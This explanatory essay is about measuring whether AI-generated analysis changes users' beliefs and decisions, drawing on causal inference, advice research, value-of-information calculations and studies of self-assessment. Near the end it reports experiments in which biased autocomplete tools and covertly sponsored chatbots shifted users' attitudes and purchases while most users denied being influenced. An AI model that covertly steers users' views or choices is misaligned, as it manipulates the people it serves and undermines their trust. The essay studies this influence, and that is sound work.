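# How to tell whether AI-generated analysis has changed a user's decisions or beliefs

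## What counts as a changed decision or belief

AI-generated analysis influences a user if it leaves them with a belief or decision they would not otherwise have had. A belief here is how likely the person thinks a claim is to be true, expressed as a probability where possible. A decision is the option the person commits to or acts on. Psychologists were measuring this kind of influence long before chatbots existed, mostly in studies of human advice and of automated aids such as autopilots, and much of their method also applies to AI-generated analysis.

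Frequent use and high ratings are poor evidence that AI-generated analysis has changed people's decisions. Nearly all of a company's managers may consult a model every week and rate its analyses highly, yet make the same decisions they would have made without it. An analysis can also change a decision without anyone noticing, for example by leaving out an option that the reader then never considers.

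### One product launch, seven outcomes

Suppose a manager at a kitchen appliance firm must decide whether to launch a coffee grinder in the spring. She leans towards launching. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the grinder will earn back its costs within two years, and she would launch it at anything above 50. Before deciding, she asks an AI model for an analysis and gets several pages on rivals, prices and likely demand. At least seven things can follow.

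| Outcome | What she believes afterwards | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Still 70% | Launches |
| The belief moves, the decision stands | 60% | Launches |
| The decision changes without the belief | Still 70% | Postpones, because the model recommended it |
| Both change | 35% | Drops the grinder |
| Only confidence rises | Still 70%, but she is surer of the figure | Launches |
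| An answer replaces "I don't know" | She now has a firm view on whether a rival will cut its price | Launches without waiting to find out |
| The set of options changes | Anything | Chooses after weighing a regional trial she had not thought of |

When people say that an analysis changed their mind, they usually mean that it changed both a belief and a decision, but an experiment may measure only the belief. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia and then consulted either their peers or ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. These results show changed beliefs among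 people much like the grinder manager. Whether they would have changed an investment depends on the price at which each person would have bought or sold, just as a drop from 70 to 60 per cent does not change the launch decision.

A decision can also change even if the belief behind it does not. For example, the manager may still think the grinder will sell but defer to the analysis because she does not want to be the person who overruled it. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, found that even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because people are reluctant to turn down help completely. They also identified a wish to share responsibility as a motive.

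A person can also finally act on a belief she already held. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of 14,779 UK adults in total. AI models tried to persuade some of them to sign a real petition, while a control group (comparable people, chosen at random) chatted with a model about something neutral. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. They also raised support for the petitions, but the versions that raised support most were not the ones that raised signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first study and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies of the second, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few points. The strategies differed little in how much they raised signing,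 so a real link could have gone undetected. A more informative exploratory analysis in the same paper found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and so didn't need to change their minds to sign. The manager may likewise have believed in the grinder for months and approve it on the day she reads the analysis.

A change in confidence is easy to miss because the estimate and the choice stay the same. In six experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015, *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*) asked people to make numerical estimates and then showed them someone else's. When the advice was close to their own figure, people often kept that figure but became more confident in it, and the closer the advice was, the more their confidence rose. A manager who becomes more confident in her 70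 per cent estimate may order more stock or skip the trial run, so the analysis can affect a later decision without anyone noticing the connection.

A more drastic change occurs when someone who would otherwise have given no answer gives one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline any question. The researchers picked questions that their model almost always got wrong, to rule out sensible delegation as an explanation for relying on it. In one of their five experiments, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the time, and people who could consult it declined 3 per cent of the time. In a later experiment with money on each answer, the rates were 41 and 8 per cent. Film trivia is very different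 from product strategy, and because the researchers chose questions the model got wrong, the results don't show how often AI models are wrong. But the manager faces the same choice when someone asks whether a rival will cut its price, and a page of plausible reasoning makes it harder for her to say if she doesn't know.

Researchers know least about changes in the set of options. *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study, approaches the question with an index that counts the distinct kinds of perspective a person considers while reasoning, regardless of the quality of the final decision. For the launch, one would ask which courses of action the manager considered and whether the regional trial was among them, because her final choice could be the same either way.

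### The comparison that nobody can observe

The table compares the manager before and after the analysis, which is convenient but slightly wrong. Her 70 per cent is a baseline, the belief she held before she saw the model's output. To measure influence, we need the counterfactual, which is what she would have believed by the end of the day if she had never seen that output. Suppose she ends at 60 per cent, but a colleague told her over lunch about a rival's new grinder. She might have come down without the model. Or suppose she ends at 70, but she was losing her nerve that day and would have fallen to 50 without the analysis. A before-and-after record would miss the large difference the analysis made.

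Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the logic in a form that statisticians still use, building on work by Donald Rubin. Take a unit *u*, here the manager on this one occasion. Let *t* be the treatment, reading the analysis, and *c* the control, not reading it. She has two potential responses: Y_t(u), the probability she would state after reading, and Y_c(u), the probability she would state at the same moment if she had not read. The effect of the analysis on her is the difference:

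Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

If a user puts her belief at 70 before reading an AI-generated analysis and at 60 afterward, her stated belief has fallen by 10 points. If she would have said 68 without reading the analysis, its effect is −8 points.

We can observe how a user responds after reading an AI's analysis or how she responds without reading it, but not both. Once she has read it, asking her again next week won't show what she would have decided or believed without it. We therefore can't observe the analysis's effect on her, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. This problem applies to every claim that an AI model changed a particular person's mind on a particular occasion, including the person's own claim.

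Holland used a light switch to explain why some everyday causal claims seem safe. When someone flicks the switch and the light comes on, nobody doubts the cause. He traced that certainty to two assumptions. Temporal stability means that the response without the treatment would have been the same later as it was earlier. Causal transience means that neither the earlier condition nor measuring the response under it affects the later response. A before-and-after comparison of beliefs needs both assumptions, but they hold less well for people than for a light switch. For example, temporal stability fails if lunch with a colleague between the two measurements would have changed the user's belief even without the AI-generated analysis.

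Measuring a belief may change it. In one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants rated their confidence after every question. With no money at stake, people without AI declined to answer only 17 per cent of the time, compared with 36 and 44 per cent in the two earlier experiments and 32 per cent in the next, which dropped the ratings. The researchers suspected that asking for a rating encouraged people to guess. The experiments used separate samples, so the comparison cannot settle the point, but it is a reason to worry that writing down "70 per cent" changes what a manager thinks next.

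Holland's other solution to the problem is to estimate the average effect across people instead of the effect on each person. Some managers, chosen at random, get the analysis and the rest do not. The difference between the two group averages estimates the average effect, E(Y_t) − E(Y_c). But the average effect can be zero even when the analysis changes every manager, for example if it moves half of them up by ten points and the other half down by ten.

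Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative, which is easy to forget when the alternative is called "no AI". Without a model, the manager might have thought no further, spent an hour on a spreadsheet, or called a colleague. Each is a different counterfactual, and the AI's effect may differ for each. The choice of alternative mattered in the Nvidia experiment, where the forecasters who did not use ChatGPT talked to their peers, which also changed their forecasts.

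### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

A manager's trust score, whether high or low, does not show what she did with the model's analysis. Trust is an attitude, while following a system's output is a behaviour, which researchers call reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention becomes action only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on. People also sometimes have to rely on a system that they do not trust much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

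The vocabulary of reliance comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning overreliance, from disuse, meaning neglect or underuse. False alarms are a common cause of disuse because people learn to ignore them. Lee and See gave examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Writers on AI mostly call these two failures overreliance and underreliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is the act of adopting a wrong output or handing over a task one should have kept, whatever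 the person feels.

The term "reliance" only describes what a user did, while "overreliance" and "underreliance" also judge it. A manager who postpones a launch because the model recommended it has relied on the model. Whether she was right to do so depends on the quality of the recommendation and of her own judgement. Raees and Papangelis use a definition from earlier work, in which appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Researchers still disagree about how to score it.

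A study can also count a user as relying on AI advice when the advice changed nothing. If a manager already intends to launch and the model recommends launching, a study that counts agreement will record her as having followed the AI. Raees and Papangelis criticise agreement counts because they cannot distinguish advice that changed someone's decision from cases where the person and the AI happened to reach the same judgement.

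### Judge, receive advice, judge again

To tell whether advice changed someone's answer, a researcher needs to know what the person thought first. Most measures of influence therefore come from the judge-advisor system, which goes back to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). A person, the judge, answers a question, receives advice, and then answers the question again, free to keep or revise the first answer. If someone dates a historical event to 1800, sees the advice 1840 and settles on 1810, the advice has moved the estimate a quarter of the way. In AI research, the advisor is a model. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequence. Four, including some of those 20, showed people the AI's advice from the start in at least part of the experiment, which leaves no first answer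 to compare with the final one.

The set-up supplies a baseline but not a counterfactual. Unless a second group also answers twice and gets no advice in between, the researcher has to assume that the judges would not have changed their answers on their own. The set-up also requires people to answer before they see any advice, which often doesn't happen in ordinary use. Many people consult a model before they have formed a view, and some software displays a suggestion before they have had the chance. The advice in these experiments is usually a single number or option, whereas the manager has several pages. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, a language model's output can be partly correct, or concern a matter with no agreed standard of correctness. The manager might accept the section on prices and dismiss the one on demand, so there would be no single piece of advice that she either took or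 refused.

A launch also differs from the typical experiment in who decides and how long they take. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) sorts 143 studies of advice into two streams. In the laboratory stream, students and other lay people answer quantitative questions within minutes, receive an anonymous stranger's opinion whether they want it or not, and revise their answers. In the organisational stream, managers and chief executives decide on strategies, products and innovations, sometimes over months, with advisors they know and reputations to protect. The grinder launch belongs in the organisational stream, but studies there typically have no record of the managers' first judgement, because researchers ask them afterwards to recall what advice they sought.

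## Asking beforehand whether the analysis could change the decision

Some analyses could not change a decision whatever they concluded, and a manager can often work this out before she reads them. She can do this by calculating the value of information, which decision theorists define as the expected gain from choosing after seeing a piece of information rather than before. The calculation requires a list of options with a payoff and a probability for each outcome, but no experiment or control group.

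### The price of a clairvoyant

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He was reacting to attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of communication to problems outside communications. Shannon's theory measures information by probabilities alone, but a decision-maker also cares what is at stake. Howard complained that, on Shannon's measure, learning that you have lost everything on the stock market is as informative as learning that you will have whale steak for supper, provided the two are equally probable.

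Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1 and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value in each range equally likely. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one or both of the unknowns. Knowing its own cost would add 1/96 to the company's expected profit. Knowing the rival's bid would add 27/96, although that range is only twice as wide. The company can act on the rival's bid far more effectively, by bidding just under it or by staying out if it is below what the work would probably cost. Knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two gains.

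No real study of the same unknown can be worth more than the clairvoyant's price. Howard advised the company not to hire cost accountants to reduce its uncertainty unless they charged considerably less than 1/96. He added that the same approach can handle an imperfect source, even an incompetent or dishonest one, so it can be applied to an AI model.

In symbols, the value of information is

VOI = Σ_s P(s) · max_a E[u(a) | s] − max_a E[u(a)]

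where *s* is a possible result of the analysis, P(s) is its probability, *a* is an act open to the decision-maker and u(a) is the payoff of that act. The first term takes each possible result, picks the best act given that result, and averages the expected payoffs. The second is the expected payoff of the best act chosen without the analysis. If the same act comes out best after every possible result, the two terms are equal and the analysis is worth nothing for this choice. Students on the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, learn this along with two companion results: the value is never negative, and it never exceeds the value of perfect information.

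### Two analyses of one launch

The grinder manager would launch at any chance of success above 50 per cent. The right threshold depends on the payoffs, and it is 50 per cent if a failure would cost as much as a success would earn. Suppose her firm's next product is an electric kettle. In thousands of pounds, a success earns 100, a failure loses 60, and not launching earns 0. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected payoff of launching is 100p − 60(1 − p), or 160p − 60, which is positive when *p* is above 0.375. She puts the chance at 0.6, which gives an expected payoff of 36, so without further information she launches.

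Suppose she could have either of two analyses. The sharp one is favourable for 80 per cent of products that go on to succeed and 30 per cent of those that fail. The vague one is favourable for 70 per cent of successes and 50 per cent of failures. For the sharp analysis, the chance of a favourable result is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. Successes account for 0.48 of that, so by Bayes' rule a favourable result should raise her belief in success to 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8.

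| | Sharp analysis | Vague analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a favourable result | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Belief after a favourable result | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Belief after an unfavourable result | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Best act after an unfavourable result | Do not launch | Launch |
| Expected payoff with the analysis | 40.8 | 36 |
| Value of the analysis | 4.8 | 0 |

The sharp analysis is valuable only because it might give an unfavourable result, which has a 0.4 chance and would lower her belief that the kettle will succeed to 0.3. Launching at that belief would lose £12,000 on average, so the analysis saves her an average of 0.4 × £12,000 = £4,800. She should spend no more than that on it, including the value of her reading time. A clairvoyant would be worth £24,000, because he would save her £60,000 in the 40% of cases where the kettle fails.

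The vague analysis can move her belief by 13 points, and a researcher who asked for her probability before and after would record a real effect on her belief, but she launches either way. If a failure meant a loss of 100 instead of 60, her threshold would be 0.5, the unfavourable result would take her below it, and the same analysis would be worth 2. The value of an analysis therefore depends on which decision it is for.

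Two analyses can sometimes be ranked without knowing the decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than another if it allows the decision-maker to do at least as well whatever set of acts is available. The sharp analysis passes this test against the vague one. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent test, whether adding noise to the stronger signal could produce the weaker one. Here it could, by reporting "favourable" 78 per cent of the time when the sharp analysis is favourable and 38 per cent when it is not. In many pairs, neither analysis passes the test against the other, and which is better depends on the choice the manager faces.

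### Writing down what would reverse the choice

A manager rarely knows how often a model's analyses favour products that later fail, but she can use her threshold to work out how strong a finding must be to change her decision. Her belief of 0.6 is odds of 3 to 2 on success, and the threshold of 0.375 is odds of 3 to 5. To lower her odds that far, a finding must be at least 2.5 times as likely if the kettle is going to fail as if it is going to succeed. The sharp analysis's unfavourable result is 3.5 times as likely if the kettle is going to fail, which is enough to stop the launch. The vague one's is only 1.7 times as likely, so she would still launch.

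She can also ask whether each finding she might expect could change her decision. News that a large rival will sell a similar kettle at half the price could well change it. A warning that the market is competitive probably couldn't, since a model might write that about almost any kettle. And if a model would endorse nearly any product its user seemed keen on, its endorsement should hardly sway her.

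She should write a short note before opening the analysis, giving her current belief, her threshold, the findings that would make her drop or postpone the launch, and what she would do in each case. If she can't think of any such finding, the analysis can't change this decision as she now sees it, and she can skip the analysis or ask a question whose answer could. If one of the listed findings turns up and she launches anyway, she will notice, whereas without the note she might persuade herself that the finding had never mattered.

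Many managers will not know their threshold. Carl Spetzler addressed this problem in a 1960s study that Howard and Matheson included in their collection. He interviewed 36 executives of one large company about hypothetical investments, each with one good and one bad outcome. He asked whether they would recommend an investment at, say, a 75 per cent chance of success, then at 60 per cent, and so on down until they wavered. The executives could generally place their threshold to within about 2.5 percentage points, though some said their first few answers were worthless. Their thresholds also varied widely. One $50 million investment would either gain $30 million or lose $25 million, so it breaks even at about a 45 per cent chance of success, but the most cautious executive wanted a 95 per cent chance.

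Two colleagues can therefore share a belief and read the same analysis, yet it could change only one colleague's decision. Someone who required a 65 per cent chance before launching the kettle would hold back at 60. The vague analysis would be useful to her, because a favourable result would raise her estimate to 68 per cent and she would launch.

### When a value of zero misleads

The vague analysis is worth nothing in the table partly because the table treats the launch as a yes-or-no choice. Suppose the firm could also order a much larger first run, which would pay 200 if the kettle succeeded and lose 240 if it failed. This beats the ordinary launch only when the chance of success is above about 64 per cent. At 60 per cent, the manager would choose the ordinary launch. A favourable result from the vague analysis would raise the chance to 68 per cent and lead her to choose the larger run,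 so the analysis would be worth 6. A result that confirms her view can therefore be valuable if it justifies committing more money, hiring earlier or cancelling a trial. Her note should include these choices of scale and timing, or she will dismiss an analysis as useless when it could have changed them.

A belief may also matter for decisions the manager hasn't reached yet. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, drew on Shannon's work to propose a measure for experiments meant to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision. The expected fall in uncertainty is about 0.03 bits for the vague analysis and about 0.19 for the sharp one, where one bit settles an even yes-or-no question. Even the vague analysis can become useful when combined with another. If a second, independent analysis of the same quality were also unfavourable, the manager's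 belief would fall from 0.47 to 0.35, below her threshold, and she would drop the kettle.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme medical example. One patient in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70 per cent of the patients who have it and 1 per cent of those who do not, using independent evidence. After one flag the chance of disease is only 6.5 per cent, which may be too low to justify treatment, so someone who valued either flag on its own could judge it worthless. After both flags the chance is 83.1 per cent.

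The most serious gap is the omission of options that nobody has listed. The formula gives the best act from a given list, and Blackwell's comparison also fixes the set of acts before the experiment begins. Neither can be used to value the regional trial, which the grinder manager had not thought of until she read about it. A calculated value of zero means only that no result would change her choice among the options she wrote down. If she suspects her list is short, she can record it, ask the model for other options, and repeat the calculation.

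### How much of the value reaches the decision

So far the manager has drawn exactly the right conclusion from everything she reads. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) and *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimate how far real people fall short of that. Both reanalysed an earlier experiment on deepfakes, which are videos manipulated with neural networks. Participants watched a video and stated how likely it was to be fake. They then saw a computer-vision model's prediction and could revise their answer.

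The method treats people's answers as a signal in their own right. If useful information influenced the answers, they should vary with the truth, and an ideal decision-maker who saw only the answers could profit from them. In the 2025 paper, the bottom of the scale is what that decision-maker could achieve with no information about the particular video. The top is what they could achieve with everything available, including the AI's predictions, people's answers and seven features of each video that researchers had labelled by hand. The AI's predictions alone carried about 65 per cent of the possible value. The answers of unaided people carried about 15 per cent, and the answers people gave with the AI's help carried about 30 per cent. (The model was also about 65 per cent accurate, but that is a separate figure.)

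People's answers were therefore about twice as informative with the AI as without it, but copying its predictions would have more than doubled the information again. Even 30 per cent is generous, because it is what an ideal reader could get from their answers after correcting for habits such as overconfidence, and the participants didn't have that correction. The figure also doesn't distinguish following the AI too often or too rarely from following it on the wrong videos.

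The 2024 analysis by Guo and colleagues identifies one clue that people missed, a flickering face. It was the feature that could have added most to unaided people's judgements and least to the AI's, apparently because the AI already used it. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed this gap, but most of it remained. People could not learn from the predictions alone that they should have been looking at the face.

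Amin and colleagues' framework, which is a mathematical model and not an experiment, helps explain why a signal's value under ideal use is an upper bound on what a user gains from it. They write the realised gain from AI assistance as

realised gain = v(A | H) − penalty

where v(A | H) is the value that the AI's signal *A* adds for someone who already has the information *H* and uses both perfectly. For common measures of error, such as squared error, the penalty is the average distance between the ideal decision and the one the person makes. It cannot be negative, and if it exceeds v(A | H), the person would have done better without the AI.

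Amin and colleagues concentrate on the mistake of treating the AI's recommendation as independent evidence when it rests on facts the person already has. Suppose the kettle manager gets an unfavourable result from the vague analysis, asks the model again, and gets the same result from the same evidence. Her belief should stay at 0.47, where launching is still worth about 15.8. If she counts the repetition as a second opinion, she lowers her belief to 0.35 and drops the product. An unfavourable result has a probability of 0.38, so this mistake costs her 6 on average, and an analysis that had no value now has a negative one. In the framework, AI advice always helps people who make this mistake if they already have less than half of the evidence behind it. If they have more than half, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and the advice helps only when the AI is accurate enough.

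So an AI's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it will help a particular user. Guo and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then after seeing an AI's estimate. They built two AIs with similar average errors, 14.3 and 14.5 per cent. One used two features of the houses that the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them. The researchers calculated that this AI could reduce the error of an ideal user who already had people's first guesses by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for the other AI. In practice, it reduced people's errors only slightly more than the other did, by 6.2 points compared with 6.0. The difference grew, to 6.9 points compared with 5.3, when the display highlighted where the AI had information that people lacked.

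Both reductions are larger than the calculated values, which are upper bounds only if people already make ideal use of what they know. Their first guesses fell short of that. Similarly, in the kettle example, a manager who believes in a 60 per cent chance of success but is too nervous to launch gives up an expected gain of 36. If the vague analysis gives her the courage to go ahead, she secures that expected gain even though the analysis has a calculated value of zero. The calculation gives a ceiling on what new information can contribute, but an analysis can also help by getting someone to act on what she already believes.

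An analysis can also make a decision worse even when the user reasons correctly. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who reads AI advice, decides how much further checking is worth the effort, and then acts. Good advice can leave her confident enough to skip checks that would have taught her more. The paper proves that this can make the final decision worse on average when there are three possible states of the world, but not when there are only two, such as success and failure. Its example is a treatment that helps severe cases a great deal, helps low-risk patients slightly and harms patients with a contraindication. As advice becomes more informative, decisions can get worse before they get better.

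In this model the person saves effort by checking less, so she may be happy with the trade-off even though her employer or patient is not. The kettle manager's note should therefore also list the checks she would make without AI, such as calling two retailers. If she reads the analysis and never makes the calls, the analysis has changed how she reached her decision, even if she launches the kettle as planned.

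## Why feeling informed, or uninfluenced, is weak evidence

A manager's own answer is weak evidence of whether an analysis influenced her, although asking her is the quickest way to find out. People are poor judges both of how much they have learned and of how far their views have moved, and they err in both directions. She might say that she learned a great deal from the analysis, or that it only told her what she already thought, and either answer could be true or mistaken.

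### Why an easy read feels like knowledge

Psychologists call the ease with which someone takes in or recalls information processing fluency. People often mistake this ease for understanding. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) describes an experiment in which Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz had people answer trivia questions and then predict whether they would recall each answer later. People were more confident that they would remember the answers they had given quickly, but they remembered the slow ones best.

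The same mistake can make people overrate an AI model's help. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues from earlier research on learning that students may reward an AI tutor for features that hold them back, such as instant answers and smooth conversation. People can also learn less when learning is easier. In seven studies with more than 10,000 people, which one of the researchers describes in PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, people who learned about a topic from a language model gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web.

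People particularly overrate their understanding of how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure that Rozenblit and Keil used to show this in 2002. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that tested whether they understood the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. The kettle manager often wants an analysis to explain a mechanism, such as how a rival's discount would take sales from her product.

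She can test herself by closing the analysis and writing out that mechanism. If she gets stuck after two sentences, she understood less than she felt she did. The exercise may also make her feel less informed about unrelated topics. In three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, then reported knowing less about something unrelated, such as how snow forms. People's ratings of their own knowledge therefore depend partly on what they were doing just beforehand.

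Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, tested whether a chatbot enlarges the illusion. They gave 102 university students four questions such as "How do zippers work?" Some students put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned explanations that the researchers had prepared. Others read the same explanations on a screen, and a control group got no explanations. The students rated how well they could explain each answer, wrote an explanation, and then rated what they had written. Ratings fell furthest in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points more than among the readers and 0.90 more than in the control group. According to *Overconfidence without Understanding*, which reports the same experiment, the chatbot users' explanations were also less accurate than the readers'. Both groups saw identical texts, so the content can't account for the difference. But the readers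 didn't know that an AI model had written theirs, so the cause could be either asking the questions or knowing that an AI had answered them.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared four chatbot designs among 85 students and recent graduates. After using a standard chatbot to learn a concept, people rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3 when a researcher graded their answers. People whose chatbot used what the researchers call future-self explanations rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. The differences in score on this task were not statistically significant, and the study had no group working without AI, so it can't show that chatbots cause overconfidence. It does show that a high self-rating doesn't guarantee good understanding. Trust questionnaires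 were no more informative, since the four groups' scores did not differ detectably.

*Beyond Access* (2026) is evidence that AI does not always make people feel cleverer than they are. It compared undergraduates' ratings of their own understanding of statistics with their scores on a test taken without help. Of the students who had practised without AI, 33 per cent were overconfident, compared with 19 per cent of those who had unrestricted access to a language model. In the latter group, 42 per cent underrated themselves. Perhaps these students knew how much of the work the model had done.

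PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which AI users were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. If everyone overrated their understanding by a fifth, a researcher could correct the ratings by lowering them all, but no such adjustment would show which answers to believe.

### How people misremember their earlier beliefs

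A manager can also be wrong about whether her view has changed, because she has to compare what she thinks now with what she remembers thinking before, and that memory can be unreliable. In a 1973 study by Goethals and Reckman, high school students gave their views on bussing children between schools to achieve racial integration, then joined small discussion groups with others who agreed with them. One member of each group was secretly working with the researchers and argued strongly for the opposite view. The students' opinions tended to shift towards his. When asked what they had originally thought, the students recalled views closer to their new opinions than to the ones they had first given.

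Wolfe and Williams found the same pattern when people changed their beliefs after reading a text, which is closer to the manager's situation. In an online survey at the start of a semester, psychology students rated their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (complete disbelief) to 9 (complete belief). The survey also included unrelated questions. The researchers invited only students who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9 on the spanking question.

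In the first experiment, 128 of these students came to the laboratory 7 to 11 weeks later. Each read a text of about 1,900 words presenting research on one side of the question, chosen at random, so about half read a case against their own belief. After a break and tests of memory and comprehension, they rated their belief again on a sheet of paper. The experimenter took that sheet away and gave them another, which asked them to circle the number they had chosen at the beginning of the semester.

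In the second experiment, 117 other students read a printed copy instead of reading one sentence at a time on a screen. They could underline and take notes as if studying for an exam. The table gives the averages for both experiments. The researchers reversed the scores of people who initially favoured spanking, so a higher number always means more movement away from the original belief.

| | Belief weeks earlier | Belief after reading | Earlier belief as recalled |
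|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, text against their belief | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, text supporting it | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, text against their belief | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, text supporting it | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, people who read a text against their belief moved by 1.79 points on average, but they remembered their original belief as only 0.44 points from their final one. If they had worked out their change from memory, they would have reported about a quarter of it. The fraction was almost the same in the second experiment.

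The text did not cause all of the 1.79-point shift. The researchers had selected people with strong views, and extreme answers tend to be milder the second time, regardless of what happens in between. That may be why even people who read a supporting text in the first experiment shifted by 0.42 points. But readers of opposing texts shifted much further, and the researchers had assigned the texts at random.

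Wolfe and Williams found no reliable link between how well students remembered or understood the text and how accurately they recalled their old belief, so careful reading did not seem to protect them from misremembering it. They suggest two explanations for the misremembering, which could both be true. One is that the new belief comes to mind most easily after reading, so people use it to reconstruct the old one. The other is that people may assume their views are stable and infer that they have always thought roughly what they think now, as the psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989. On either account, a manager who has become less keen on the kettle may sincerely say that she never liked it much.

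People asked directly whether they changed their minds can also make the opposite error and report a change that did not happen. Wolfe and Williams point to experiments in which people read arguments on both sides of a controversy. Participants asked how their attitudes have changed often say they have become more extreme, but researchers usually don't find this when they compare ratings from before and after.

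### Influence that people deny

These experiments used texts written by people, and the readers knew they were reading an argument. An AI writing assistant can influence someone who thinks she is only getting help with her sentences. In two experiments reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), a total of 2,582 people wrote short essays on social issues, some of them using an autocomplete tool that the researchers had instructed to favour one side.

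Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes both experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. As they typed, some saw suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A control group wrote without help. On a five-point scale, the tool users' attitudes were afterwards nearly half a point closer to the tool's position than the control group's were. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent of tool users who had accepted none of the suggestions.

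The new arguments alone might have persuaded the people who used the autocomplete, so a third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing unaided. The list had less effect than the autocomplete. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the autocomplete influences people partly by leading them to put the biased view into their own writing. They did not design the experiments to show why writing it would shift someone's attitude. People might adjust their attitudes to match what they wrote, infer their attitudes from it, or simply have the favoured arguments fresher in their minds.

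In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the attitudes of 1,097 people on four other topics weeks beforehand. Users of the biased tool moved towards its position, while the control group's attitudes did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

About three-quarters of the participants who had AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Dolan reports that most participants completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. Some of them may have been right, because an average shift of half a point is possible even if many people's views didn't change, but we can't tell which ones from their denials.

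Whether users suspect bias is also weak evidence of whether they were influenced. In two experiments with 2,012 people, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that AI models could steer shoppers towards sponsored products very effectively. When a model covertly tried to persuade people, only 22.3 per cent of them reported any bias. Even when the researchers warned people and labelled the sponsored products, only 35.1 per cent correctly identified which products the model had promoted.

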